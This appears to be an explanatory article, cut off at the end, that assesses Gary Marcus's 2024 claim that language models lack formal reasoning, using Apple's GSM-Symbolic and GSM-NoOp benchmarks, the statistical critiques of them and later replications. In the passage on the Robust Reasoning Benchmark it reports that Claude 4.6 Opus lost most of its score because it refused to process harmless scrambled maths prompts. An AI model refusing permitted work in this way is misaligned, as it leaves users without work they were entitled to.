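# Gary Marcus on Apple's GSM-Symbolic study: the October 2024 claim that language models do not reason formally, and how it has held up

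## What Marcus claimed and forecast in October 2024

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine learning company that Uber acquired. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks alone cannot account for human reasoning. In a post on his Substack newsletter on 11 October 2024, *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he presented a new Apple study as confirmation of that argument and used it to forecast what AI companies could and could not build.

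A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs are right. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In 2024, researchers relied heavily on GSM8K to measure how well LLMs handle arithmetic. GSM8K is a public set of about 8,800 grade-school word problems from 2021, 1,319 of them for testing. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, GPT-3 had scored 35% about three years earlier, and the models of autumn 2024 scored up to 95%. The models may have learned to reason through such problems, or the scores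 may have been inflated because the test questions, which anyone can download, had ended up in the training data, a fault known as data contamination.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The company saw o1 as groundwork for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

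Marcus uses "formal reasoning" to mean applying abstract rules to variables, where the rules work the same way whatever names or values fill them. His 2022 *Nautilus* essay for general readers, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, illustrates this with school algebra. Given x = y + 2, anyone can set y to 12 and get 14, and the rule works equally well for a value of y that nobody has tried before. The rival description is that LLMs match patterns, which means they find solution steps in the training data that resemble the question and imitate them.

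### The post, exhibit by exhibit

Marcus began with the Apple paper, *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, and found that accuracy varied from one filling to the next. But the sentence Marcus quoted came from a thread on X by the senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar, who wrote that the team had found "no evidence of formal reasoning in language models". Mirzadeh and colleagues are more guarded in the paper. They propose the inability to reason as a hypothesis to explain the falling scores, and conclude that the models' behaviour may be closer to pattern matching than to logic. The claim became stronger with each version, from "may be" in the paper to "no evidence" in the thread to "don't" in Marcus's title.

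The Apple team also defines logical reasoning slightly differently from Marcus, as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. It stresses novelty because that separates reasoning from memorised solutions. Marcus's definition requires a system to reason the same way whatever values a problem contains. A system could meet Apple's definition but not his if, for instance, it solved new problems correctly most of the time but failed when someone renamed the characters.

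Marcus called the drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp particularly damning. In this variant, each problem gains a sentence that looks relevant but does not change the answer. He pointed to a precedent, a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford, which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had quoted in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. His central forecast was that there was "no way" to build reliable agents on a foundation where an irrelevant word or two can change the answer.

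The post then turned from altered problems to larger ones. An analysis of o1 by Subbarao Kambhampati's team had found that it planned passably on small problems but quickly got worse on larger ones. Older models and o1 also became less accurate at multiplication as the numbers grew, while a calculator would stay at 100%. LLMs also kept breaking the rules of chess. Finally, Marcus predicted that Elon Musk's planned robotaxis would handle common situations but struggle in some unusual ones. He added that the public would probably never get systematic data on this, which makes it the hardest of his predictions to check.

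Marcus anticipated the objection that any single error proves little. He answered that the errors were too broad and systematic to dismiss one by one, and he included the chess evidence while calling it anecdotal. That answer is reasonable, but his examples do not all bear on formal reasoning in the same way. Changing a name in a problem leaves the required steps unchanged, so it should not affect a system that applies a rule to variables. Lengthening a multiplication adds steps, and even a person who knows the rule well makes more mistakes on long multiplications.

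Marcus ended by arguing that symbol manipulation, the use of explicit variables and operations on them as in algebra and ordinary programming, "must be part of the mix". In an adjacent sentence, he called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation, "likely a necessary condition" for progress. The word "likely" makes this the weaker claim, and it seems fairest to hold him to it.

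### The argument of 1998

Behind the post lies an experiment small enough to follow by hand. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), sets it out with four-digit binary numbers:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People notice that the output equals the input and apply that rule to a number they have not seen before, so when given 1111 they answer 1111. A simple network trained on even binary numbers (those ending in 0) generally returns 1110.

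*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) gives the full version. Marcus built networks with ten input, ten intermediate and ten output units. When he trained one on all 1,024 ten-digit binary patterns, it learned to copy them. When he trained one on only the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones, turning 1111111111 into 1111111110. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of intermediate units, the number of layers and the order of the examples.

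The cause lies in back-propagation, the standard training method, which changes each connection by a product:

weight change = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

In the even-number examples, the last input unit always has activation 0, so the product is also 0 and the connections leading out of that unit never change. The last output unit always has a target of 0, so training pushes it towards 0 regardless of the rest of the input. The error signal for each output unit depends only on that unit's own output and target, so learning to copy the first nine digits does not help the network copy the tenth. A computer's copy instruction, by contrast, works on whatever the variable contains, familiar or not.

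Marcus argued that a network of this type is a poor model of how people generalise, because people shown the same examples conclude that the last digit should be copied too. He did not call the network's answer a mistake. The examples fit the rule "copy everything, but end in 0", since the last digit of the output had never been a 1 in training.

He also argued that more training examples would not help, which is where his later views on scale begin. A network could learn "a rose is a rose" and similar sentences for 999 different words, he argued, and still fail on the thousandth. Training on a second task did not help either. He first trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, so that it had plenty of practice with a final 1. He then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It did not learn to reverse odd numbers, such as 11001, which should become 10011.

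The proof applies only to networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by back-propagation or a similarly local method. Marcus showed that a network with one unit per variable can copy any number. He also accepted that some networks with many units per variable implement an algebraic rule if their weights happen to be right, so his objection was to what such networks learn rather than what they can represent.

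There is a further gap between the 1998 result and the Apple study, and the post does not mention it. Marcus defined the "training space" strictly. An input lies inside it if every one of its features has occurred somewhere in training, even if that combination of features is new. Generalising inside the space is, informally, interpolation, and generalising outside it is extrapolation. His proof covers extrapolation only, and he explicitly left open how well networks interpolate. But the names in GSM-Symbolic are common ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately kept their numbers close to the range in GSM8K. An LLM has met all of these many times. On the strict definition most of the Apple problems look like interpolation, which means the 1998 proof does not predict failure on them. (Marcus could answer that what counts is the training space for the particular function, as in the reversal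 experiment. That is harder to pin down for a model that has read much of the internet.)

### From extrapolation to distribution shift

By 2024 Marcus was making a looser and much wider argument. In a post of 1 August 2024, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he traced the troubles of generative AI to outliers, cases too far from the examples in training, and quoted his 1998 paper as the source of the idea. He noted that people now often call this the problem of distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model learned from and those it has to deal with. He used it to explain the trouble with long multiplication, since no training set can include all the large products, and a driverless-car crash. The car had encountered an overturned double trailer, and Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, blamed the lack of such pictures in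 its training.

In the October post, Marcus wrote about extrapolation and never used the phrase "distribution shift". He made the connection explicit in an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. He described the even-and-odd experiment as an early example of distribution shift and said the Apple researchers were "basically showing the same thing".

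The newer version of the argument is broader than the 1998 version but less precise. The 1998 version had a clear boundary, so one could tell which side an input fell on. The newer version depends on a problem's distance from the training data but provides no way to measure it. Companies keep that data secret, as Marcus has himself complained, so an outsider can explain any failure by calling the problem distant and any success by calling it close. The claim can be tested only where an experimenter controls the change, and the main appeal of Apple's templates is that they allow this.

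### Who forecast what about scale

In the October post, Marcus did not say how reliable an agent would have to be to prove him wrong, or by when. He wrote that after 25 years of promises he would need more than hand-waving to believe that a fix compatible with LLMs was within reach, which expresses doubt but does not predict that no fix would come.

The post also does not say outright that larger models will fail in the same way. That claim came from Farajtabar, who said, according to The Decoder, that more data, parameters (the adjustable weights) and computing power would produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners". He did not rule out that larger models might reason better.

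In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described "scaling laws", regular patterns in how language models get better at predicting text as they grow. Marcus replied in the Nautilus essay of March 2022 that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, that the laws were observations which might stop holding, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Meta and others had responded with public mockery.

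The blogger Scott Alexander was a more useful opponent. He pointed out in 2022 that GPT-3 and its updates had fixed most of the errors on Marcus's published lists. Marcus granted the improvement but, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4, and added that he could retire if LLMs alone ever stopped being weak at understanding the world. Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. But he disputed the inference from current failures to future ones, since each model had failed less than the one before. Marcus gave no comparable probability for his own view, but Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

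Marcus's language grew firmer in 2024. *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* made that case in April. In late July, Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that he had a "strong intuition" that LLMs would never work reliably, at least in the general form that people had hoped for. He also wrote that there was no path to artificial general intelligence without neurosymbolic AI. The July essay included a dated forecast, that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within 12 months, but this was a claim about the market. A month after the Apple post, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that scaling was running out.

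In the July essay, Marcus also cited two systems he counted as neurosymbolic, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which had reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both combine a language model with symbolic software that carries out or checks the deductions. He compared the LLM's role to a times table, which helps an adult multiply but is not the whole method.

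### The claims to test

Put together, the post and the statements around it come to five claims, which can stand or fall separately.

1. The failures are real. Changing names and numbers, adding an irrelevant sentence or lengthening a problem lowers accuracy by more than chance, and faults in the tests do not explain the drop.
2. The failures show an absence of formal reasoning. A model that applies the right rule and sometimes slips, or that misreads an ambiguous question, would also lose marks, so the scores alone do not settle this.
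3. Scale will not remove the failures. In 2024 "scale" mostly meant more data, parameters and computing power in training. Reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer, and an improvement that comes from there counts less clearly against Marcus.
4. Nobody can build reliable agents on LLMs. Marcus set no standard of reliability, so any verdict has to supply one.
5. Progress needs symbolic machinery. An LLM that hands its work to a calculator or a proof checker fits his description of a hybrid. The awkward case is an LLM that works unaided and has learned something like a rule over variables in its own weights, because *The Algebraic Mind* would count such a network as an implementation of symbol manipulation and not as an alternative to it.

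## Changing the names and numbers in a problem

Of the examples Marcus cites, the problems with changed names and numbers most directly test formal reasoning as he defines it, because the method of solution stays the same. The 2024 evidence that models fail on these problems is weaker than it first looked, at least for the strongest models. The best support for Marcus on this point comes from a different set of puzzles.

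### From question to template

In one GSM8K question, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. To make a template, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the name and the numbers with variables, gave each variable a range of permitted values, and added conditions that keep the answer correct. In one of the resulting questions, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, and the same subtraction gives 90 balls.

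Apple's researchers chose the 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set. They filled in each question's template 50 times, producing 50 exams of 100 questions, each with one version of every template. They reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They then tested 25 models on the exams, four from OpenAI and 21 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt began with eight example problems from GSM8K, solved step by step. All but the two o1 models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so differences in their scores between exams come from the questions and not from randomness in the answers.

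The table gives five of the results, in per cent. "Spread" is the standard deviation, the typical distance of an exam score from the average, in percentage points. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

| Model | 100 originals | Average of 50 exams | Spread across exams | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
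| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

All but three of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on the new versions, though GPT-4o's margin was only a tenth of a point. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested data contamination as one explanation, since having seen the original problems in training would help a model on those but not on the new versions.

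The thread that Marcus quoted included the claim that changing names can alter results by about 10%. The paper's claim about names is weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, then only the numbers, then both, and found the models fairly robust to new names and much more sensitive to new numbers. When only the names changed, a model's score on the original problems was close to the middle of its exam scores. The 10% is therefore probably the gap between a model's best and worst exams, not a fall in its average. Changing only the names is also the cleaner test of the two, despite its smaller effect, because new numbers change the arithmetic as well as the wording.

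### How much of the variation is chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied at all from one exam to the next. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that variation of this size is to be expected.

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of getting any question right. Its score on n questions will then vary by luck, as the number of heads varies in a run of coin tosses, with a standard deviation of

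√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that is right 95% of the time, on 100 questions, the standard deviation expected from chance is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. GPT-4o's observed standard deviation was 1.87 points. In every row of the table, the observed spread is smaller than chance alone would produce. The expected spread also grows as accuracy falls towards one half, so weaker models should have more variable scores, as they did.

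The score on the originals is subject to the same luck, and there is only one such score per model. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 exams differed from it. For most models it did. But an average of 50 exams is very precise, so the score on almost any single exam will differ from it by more than its margin of error. Phi-3.5-mini's average has a margin of error of about one point, while its scores on single exams were typically more than three points from that average. The same test would therefore have found a difference between the average and most of the 50 exams.

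In their ICLR Blogposts analysis, Ivanova's team used a test that allows for chance variation in scores on both the original problems and the new versions. They counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference, three did worse on the new versions (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Because many of the models are closely related, pooling them is awkward, so the team picked seven fairly independent ones, first taking the largest in each family and then the smallest. This gave weak evidence of a general decline, since the drop was barely significant in the first set (p = 0.047) and not significant in the second (p = 0.078).

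Two of the four significant cases are probably errors in Apple's table. Developers often release a model in two forms, a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. In the revised paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-7b and its instruct version have the same GSM-Symbolic average (25.6) and spread (3.25), although they scored 50 and 33 on the originals. The two Llama3-8b models also share an average (74.6) and spread (2.94), although they scored 61 and 74 on the originals. Two different models are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the open models again and got different figures for the base models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, a drop of 0.3 points instead of 24.4. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0 to 47.4, whereas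 it rose in Apple's table. The other two significant cases are Phi-2 and the Mistral model.

Ivanova's team also noticed that some new questions were harder. In the toy template, Apple's range for the total runs from 100 to 500 and its range for the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot reproduce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. To estimate the effect, the team measured how often two small models got plain additions wrong as the numbers grew. According to the ICLR Blogposts estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would complete the three operations in the toy problem correctly 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was under one point. Because the calculation uses a single template, it shows that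 larger numbers could matter but gives little evidence of how much they did.

### Apple's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered both objections in the revised paper. To address the arithmetic objection, they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. That difference compounds to about two points over a solution of three or four steps, but the model's score fell by almost eight. For this model, at least, arithmetic errors explain only part of the decline.

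The Apple researchers rejected the comparison to coin tosses. They gave the example of a student who can do all grade-school mathematics but no high-school mathematics, and who therefore scores 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind. They argued that a true reasoner should likewise solve every renamed copy of a question if it solves the original, and fail every copy if it fails the original, so the expected variance is zero. Gemma2-9b did not behave this way. The researchers conceded that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly.

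The reply restates Marcus's definition of formal reasoning in statistical terms, and the spreads in the table give it some support. A model that always solved 95 templates and never solved the other five would have a spread of zero. GPT-4o's variance (the square of the standard deviation) was about 70% of what coin-tossing would produce, which suggests that it missed many questions it could solve with other names and numbers.

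But the reply also changes the claim from one that scores fall when a problem's surface details change to one that scores are not perfectly steady. A person who knows the method and makes one slip in fifty sums would fail that standard too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people's scores vary and say they believe the variance is extremely small, but they did not measure it.

### The 2026 re-run

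Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the 21 open models and analyzed the results without assuming that all questions are equally hard. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, then estimates how much new names and numbers change the odds of a right answer. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, in each case a decline.

Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, so eight significant results are more than expected from luck alone, but some of them could still be false alarms. After a standard correction for running many tests, only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. Nineteen of the 20 models did at least slightly worse on the variants, but they all faced the same 100 originals, so this could have happened because those originals were a little easier than their variants.

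The original questions were easier in at least one respect. Długosz and colleagues found that the integers in the variants are systematically larger, although Apple had said the range hardly changed. They scored each question by the size of its numbers (the sum of the logarithms of its integers, which is roughly a count of digits) and included the score in their analysis. The decline was then no longer significant for four of the eight models.

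They also asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With one version of this prompt, none of the declines was significant. With another, only Phi-3.5-mini's was, and barely. Phi-2's 20-point fall disappeared. With the simpler code prompt, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. So Phi-2, the only model whose decline without code was still significant after correction, seems to have set up the problems well enough but had trouble with the calculation.

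Two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, look more like what Marcus described. Larger integers did not explain their declines, which appeared only with the original prompt format. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than that these models reproduce patterns from their training data, which is what Apple proposed for all 25 models. However, they reached this explanation by elimination, and neither decline is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

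The re-run left out OpenAI's closed models, partly because of the cost, and every model in it had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Apple's own results are therefore still the evidence for the strongest models of 2024. GPT-4o's score did not really change, o1-mini's rose slightly, and o1-preview's fell by 3.3 points, when a score on a single exam would typically vary by 2.6 points through chance alone. Those figures do not show that the best models of the time failed when the names and numbers changed.

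### Harder problems and later models

Grade-school problems are so easy for strong models that a weakness may not show. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each. One version can still be solved by the original method and usually changes only the numbers, while the other makes an equally small edit that stops that method from working.

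For example, suppose ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the method-breaking version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore speak second, which lowers the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, sometimes treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12.

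| Model | Original | Same method | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

The middle column corresponds to GSM-Symbolic, and the two reasoning models' scores did not fall there. The last column is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues designed those versions to need more difficult mathematics, so some fall was inevitable. They inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors by hand and put 40% of them down to memorisation, meaning that the model applied a familiar technique without checking whether it still fitted. This differs from failing to apply a rule to new values, but it is close to what people usually mean by pattern matching.

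The strongest evidence on Marcus's side comes from a short puzzle. A girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues changed only N and M, kept both at 7 or below, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and wrong almost every time with another. Neither chance nor trouble with arithmetic can explain such a large swing, given so many trials and such small numbers. The models also did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer.

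Reasoning models did better on average, but the scores of many still varied widely. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 97% on a selection of MATH problems but averaged only 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends, and its scores differed greatly depending on the numbers used. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, though Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that similar puzzles had been in the models' training data. They acknowledge that they tested only a small family of related puzzles. They also think Apple's benchmark offers no conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems.

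By spring 2026, the best closed models could handle much stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics alone, such as reversing the words or weaving two problems together letter by letter. In nearly every case, they told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for open-weight models. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because the model refused to process the scrambled prompts.

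Most of these changes test whether a model can decode text, which has little to do with Marcus's claim, but two are more relevant. In one, the prompt replaces words with their opposites and defines "most" to mean "least". In the other, it wraps ordinary terms in arbitrary symbols and defines those. To solve such a problem, a model has to use the meaning the prompt assigns to a word, much as algebra works with whatever value a variable has. Golikov and colleagues report that all the models, including the open ones, handled this kind of substitution relatively well.

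Even the strong models were not perfectly consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems when Golikov and colleagues wrote them into a grid in rows that ran alternately forwards and backwards, but 65% when the same text ran down and up the columns. That falls short of the standard in Apple's reply, by which a true reasoner that solves a problem should also solve every superficially altered copy. But the mathematics was identical in both grids, so the model probably lost marks because it had trouble reading the text, not solving the problems.

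## Adding a sentence that does not matter

The irrelevant sentences in GSM-NoOp lowered accuracy far more than changing the names and numbers did. Every model that Apple tested did worse, and the drops were too large to be due to chance. This makes GSM-NoOp Marcus's strongest evidence. The dispute is over whether the models failed to reason or made a fair guess that the extra sentence was part of the problem.

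In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, and the smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini correctly calculated 88, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis to get 83 and answered 185. Llama3-8B made the same mistake.

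Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence of this kind to the GSM-Symbolic templates. The table shows the results for six of the 25 models, in per cent. The last column gives the fall in score as a share of the model's GSM-Symbolic score.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
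| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |

The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 65%. Only Phi-3-mini fell that far, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The range of 17.5 to 65.7 points that Harrison Dupré gives in *Top “Reasoning” AI Models Can be Brought to Their Knees* is also measured from GSM8K, and o1-preview had the smallest drop. GSM-Symbolic is the better baseline because its questions come from the same templates as GSM-NoOp's and differ mainly in lacking the extra sentence.

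These scores give mixed evidence on whether scale helps. In the Gemma 2 family, the instruct models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 15.7%, 22.3% and 30.0% on GSM-NoOp. But the larger models also had higher GSM-Symbolic scores to begin with, and the share of that score each model lost, between 60% and 72%, did not fall steadily with size. The results for the reasoning models are also mixed. o1-preview lost half as many points as GPT-4o, but o1-mini lost nearly as many as GPT-4o.

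Ivanova's team, which was sceptical about the effect of new names and numbers, also tested this drop in its ICLR Blogposts analysis. Every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions. Both sets of seven fairly independent models also did significantly worse as a group (p = 0.016, the lowest this test can give for seven models). The team called the GSM-NoOp results the most interesting in Apple's paper for the debate over reasoning and pattern matching.

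The weakness was already known. The 2017 study by Jia and Liang that Marcus cited tested reading-comprehension systems, before LLMs existed. A closer precedent came in 2023, when Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant context to GSM8K problems and found that it could lower LLMs' scores. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, Shi's team concentrated on prompting techniques. The Apple team claimed to have found a deeper fault that examples in the prompt do not fix.

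### What worked examples did

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight GSM8K examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the test question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant sentence. A model then only had to repeat the same steps and ignore the irrelevant sentence. Scores barely changed for most of the models shown. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better with the new examples, which the Apple researchers thought notable but did not explain.

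In another experiment, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions, and each solution ignored the irrelevant sentence in its question. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The paper concludes that neither examples nor fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of problem) will easily fix the fault. The evidence about fine-tuning is thin, since the paper's only fine-tuning experiment tested longer problems rather than problems with irrelevant sentences.

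Ivanova's team noticed that these results don't fit well with Apple's own explanation. Eight solutions to the same question should be ideal for a pattern matcher, so the failure suggests that the models were poor at matching patterns within the prompt. Apple could answer that patterns from training overrode the ones in the prompt. Its paper offers a similar explanation, that models learn to turn every statement into an operation because training problems rarely contain useless facts. For example, they tend to treat "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context.

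### Is the sentence really irrelevant?

People who write problems usually include a fact for a reason. A solver who reads that five kiwis were small may infer that those five should not count. On this view, a model that leaves them out has misjudged what the questioner wanted, but its reasoning is otherwise sound. This objection fits some of Apple's three printed examples much better than others.

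The added detail is hardest to read as relevant in a problem about school supplies. Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11.00 each and a ream of paper at $19. How much should he pay now, assuming that prices were 10% cheaper last year because of inflation? He should pay 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90. But the listed prices are today's and so is the bill, so last year's prices don't seem to matter on any reading.

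The kiwi problem is nearly as clear. The word "but" hints that the small kiwis are an exception, though nothing suggests that Oliver threw them away.

The objection is strongest for a problem about a café. A sourdough loaf costs $9 and a muffin $3, and the customers buy ten of each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins? Apple's answer is 90 − 30 = $60, because giving a loaf away does not refund its price. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 63 − 24 = $39. One of the printed solutions calculates the $90 and the $30, then subtracts the donations to find the cost of what the customers are "actually keeping". That answers a different question from Apple's, but the reading is defensible because the wording makes the donation a condition.

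Apple did not test any children or adults on such problems, so nobody knows how many of them would also answer $39. According to the Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024), the researchers supposed, plausibly, that schoolchildren are much better at telling relevant details from irrelevant ones.

Apple's eight examples of ignoring an irrelevant sentence are some evidence against the objection. If a model was only unsure whether the added sentence was meant to matter, the examples should have made clear that it could be ignored. But the paper describes this result for only two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. Both are small, and they may have been bad at using hints of any kind.

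Ivanova's team suggested a more direct check, which is to warn the model in the prompt that some of the information might be irrelevant. If the warning restored the scores, that would indicate that the models could distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones but had been treating them all as relevant by default. This would not fully answer Marcus, whose concern was with agents. An agent that reads e-mails and web pages constantly encounters irrelevant facts that no one has marked in advance.

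### A replication in 2026

An independent replication in March 2026 examined whether the added sentences were ambiguous. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic questions but not GSM-NoOp, so the replicators had to create their own distracting sentences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 add one to each of 1,000 questions, ten from each template, with Apple's three printed examples as a guide. After they discarded malformed ones, 945 remained. They then asked GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, to label each sentence as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of them, about 12%, truly irrelevant.

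The replicators tested GPT-4o (in the version current at the time of Apple's study), Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, they found almost the same drop as Apple had. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from no change. GPT-4o's result matters most for judging what Marcus said in 2024. The same model lost 32 points in Apple's test, so progress since then cannot explain its small drop on the filtered questions.

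The sample is small, but large enough to reveal a drop of 30 points. For a model that is right 95% of the time, chance alone typically moves a score on 117 questions by about two points, so a real drop of three or four points could have gone unnoticed.

The filter is a bigger worry. When Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the same sentences, it passed 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two models' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is reassuring that the drop disappeared whichever model did the filtering, but both auditors were language models, and a sentence that confuses one model may well confuse another. If the auditor labels such sentences ambiguous, the filter will keep the ones that are easy for models.

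The rejected sentences suggest that this happened at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected a sentence saying that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before, on the grounds that either price might be valid. But Liam's problem also gives an old price alongside a current one, and o1-preview's mistake there was the plainest of the three. A filter this strict might well have removed that problem too.

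Other rejections were sound. One sentence said that a review had turned three of a basketball player's three-point baskets into two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. A model that read carefully and used this fact would have been marked wrong. Because the drops matched, the replicators inferred that Apple's sentences were probably much like their own unfiltered ones. This is possible, but two sets of questions can produce the same drop for different reasons, and Apple's paper does not explain how the team wrote or vetted the extra sentences. The replication makes it likely that ambiguity caused a good part of Apple's result. Measuring how much would require having a group of people solve Apple's questions.

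### Famous puzzles made trivial

Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for a related failure. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) created 97 "unpuzzles" by editing well-known puzzles as lightly as possible to make their answers obvious.

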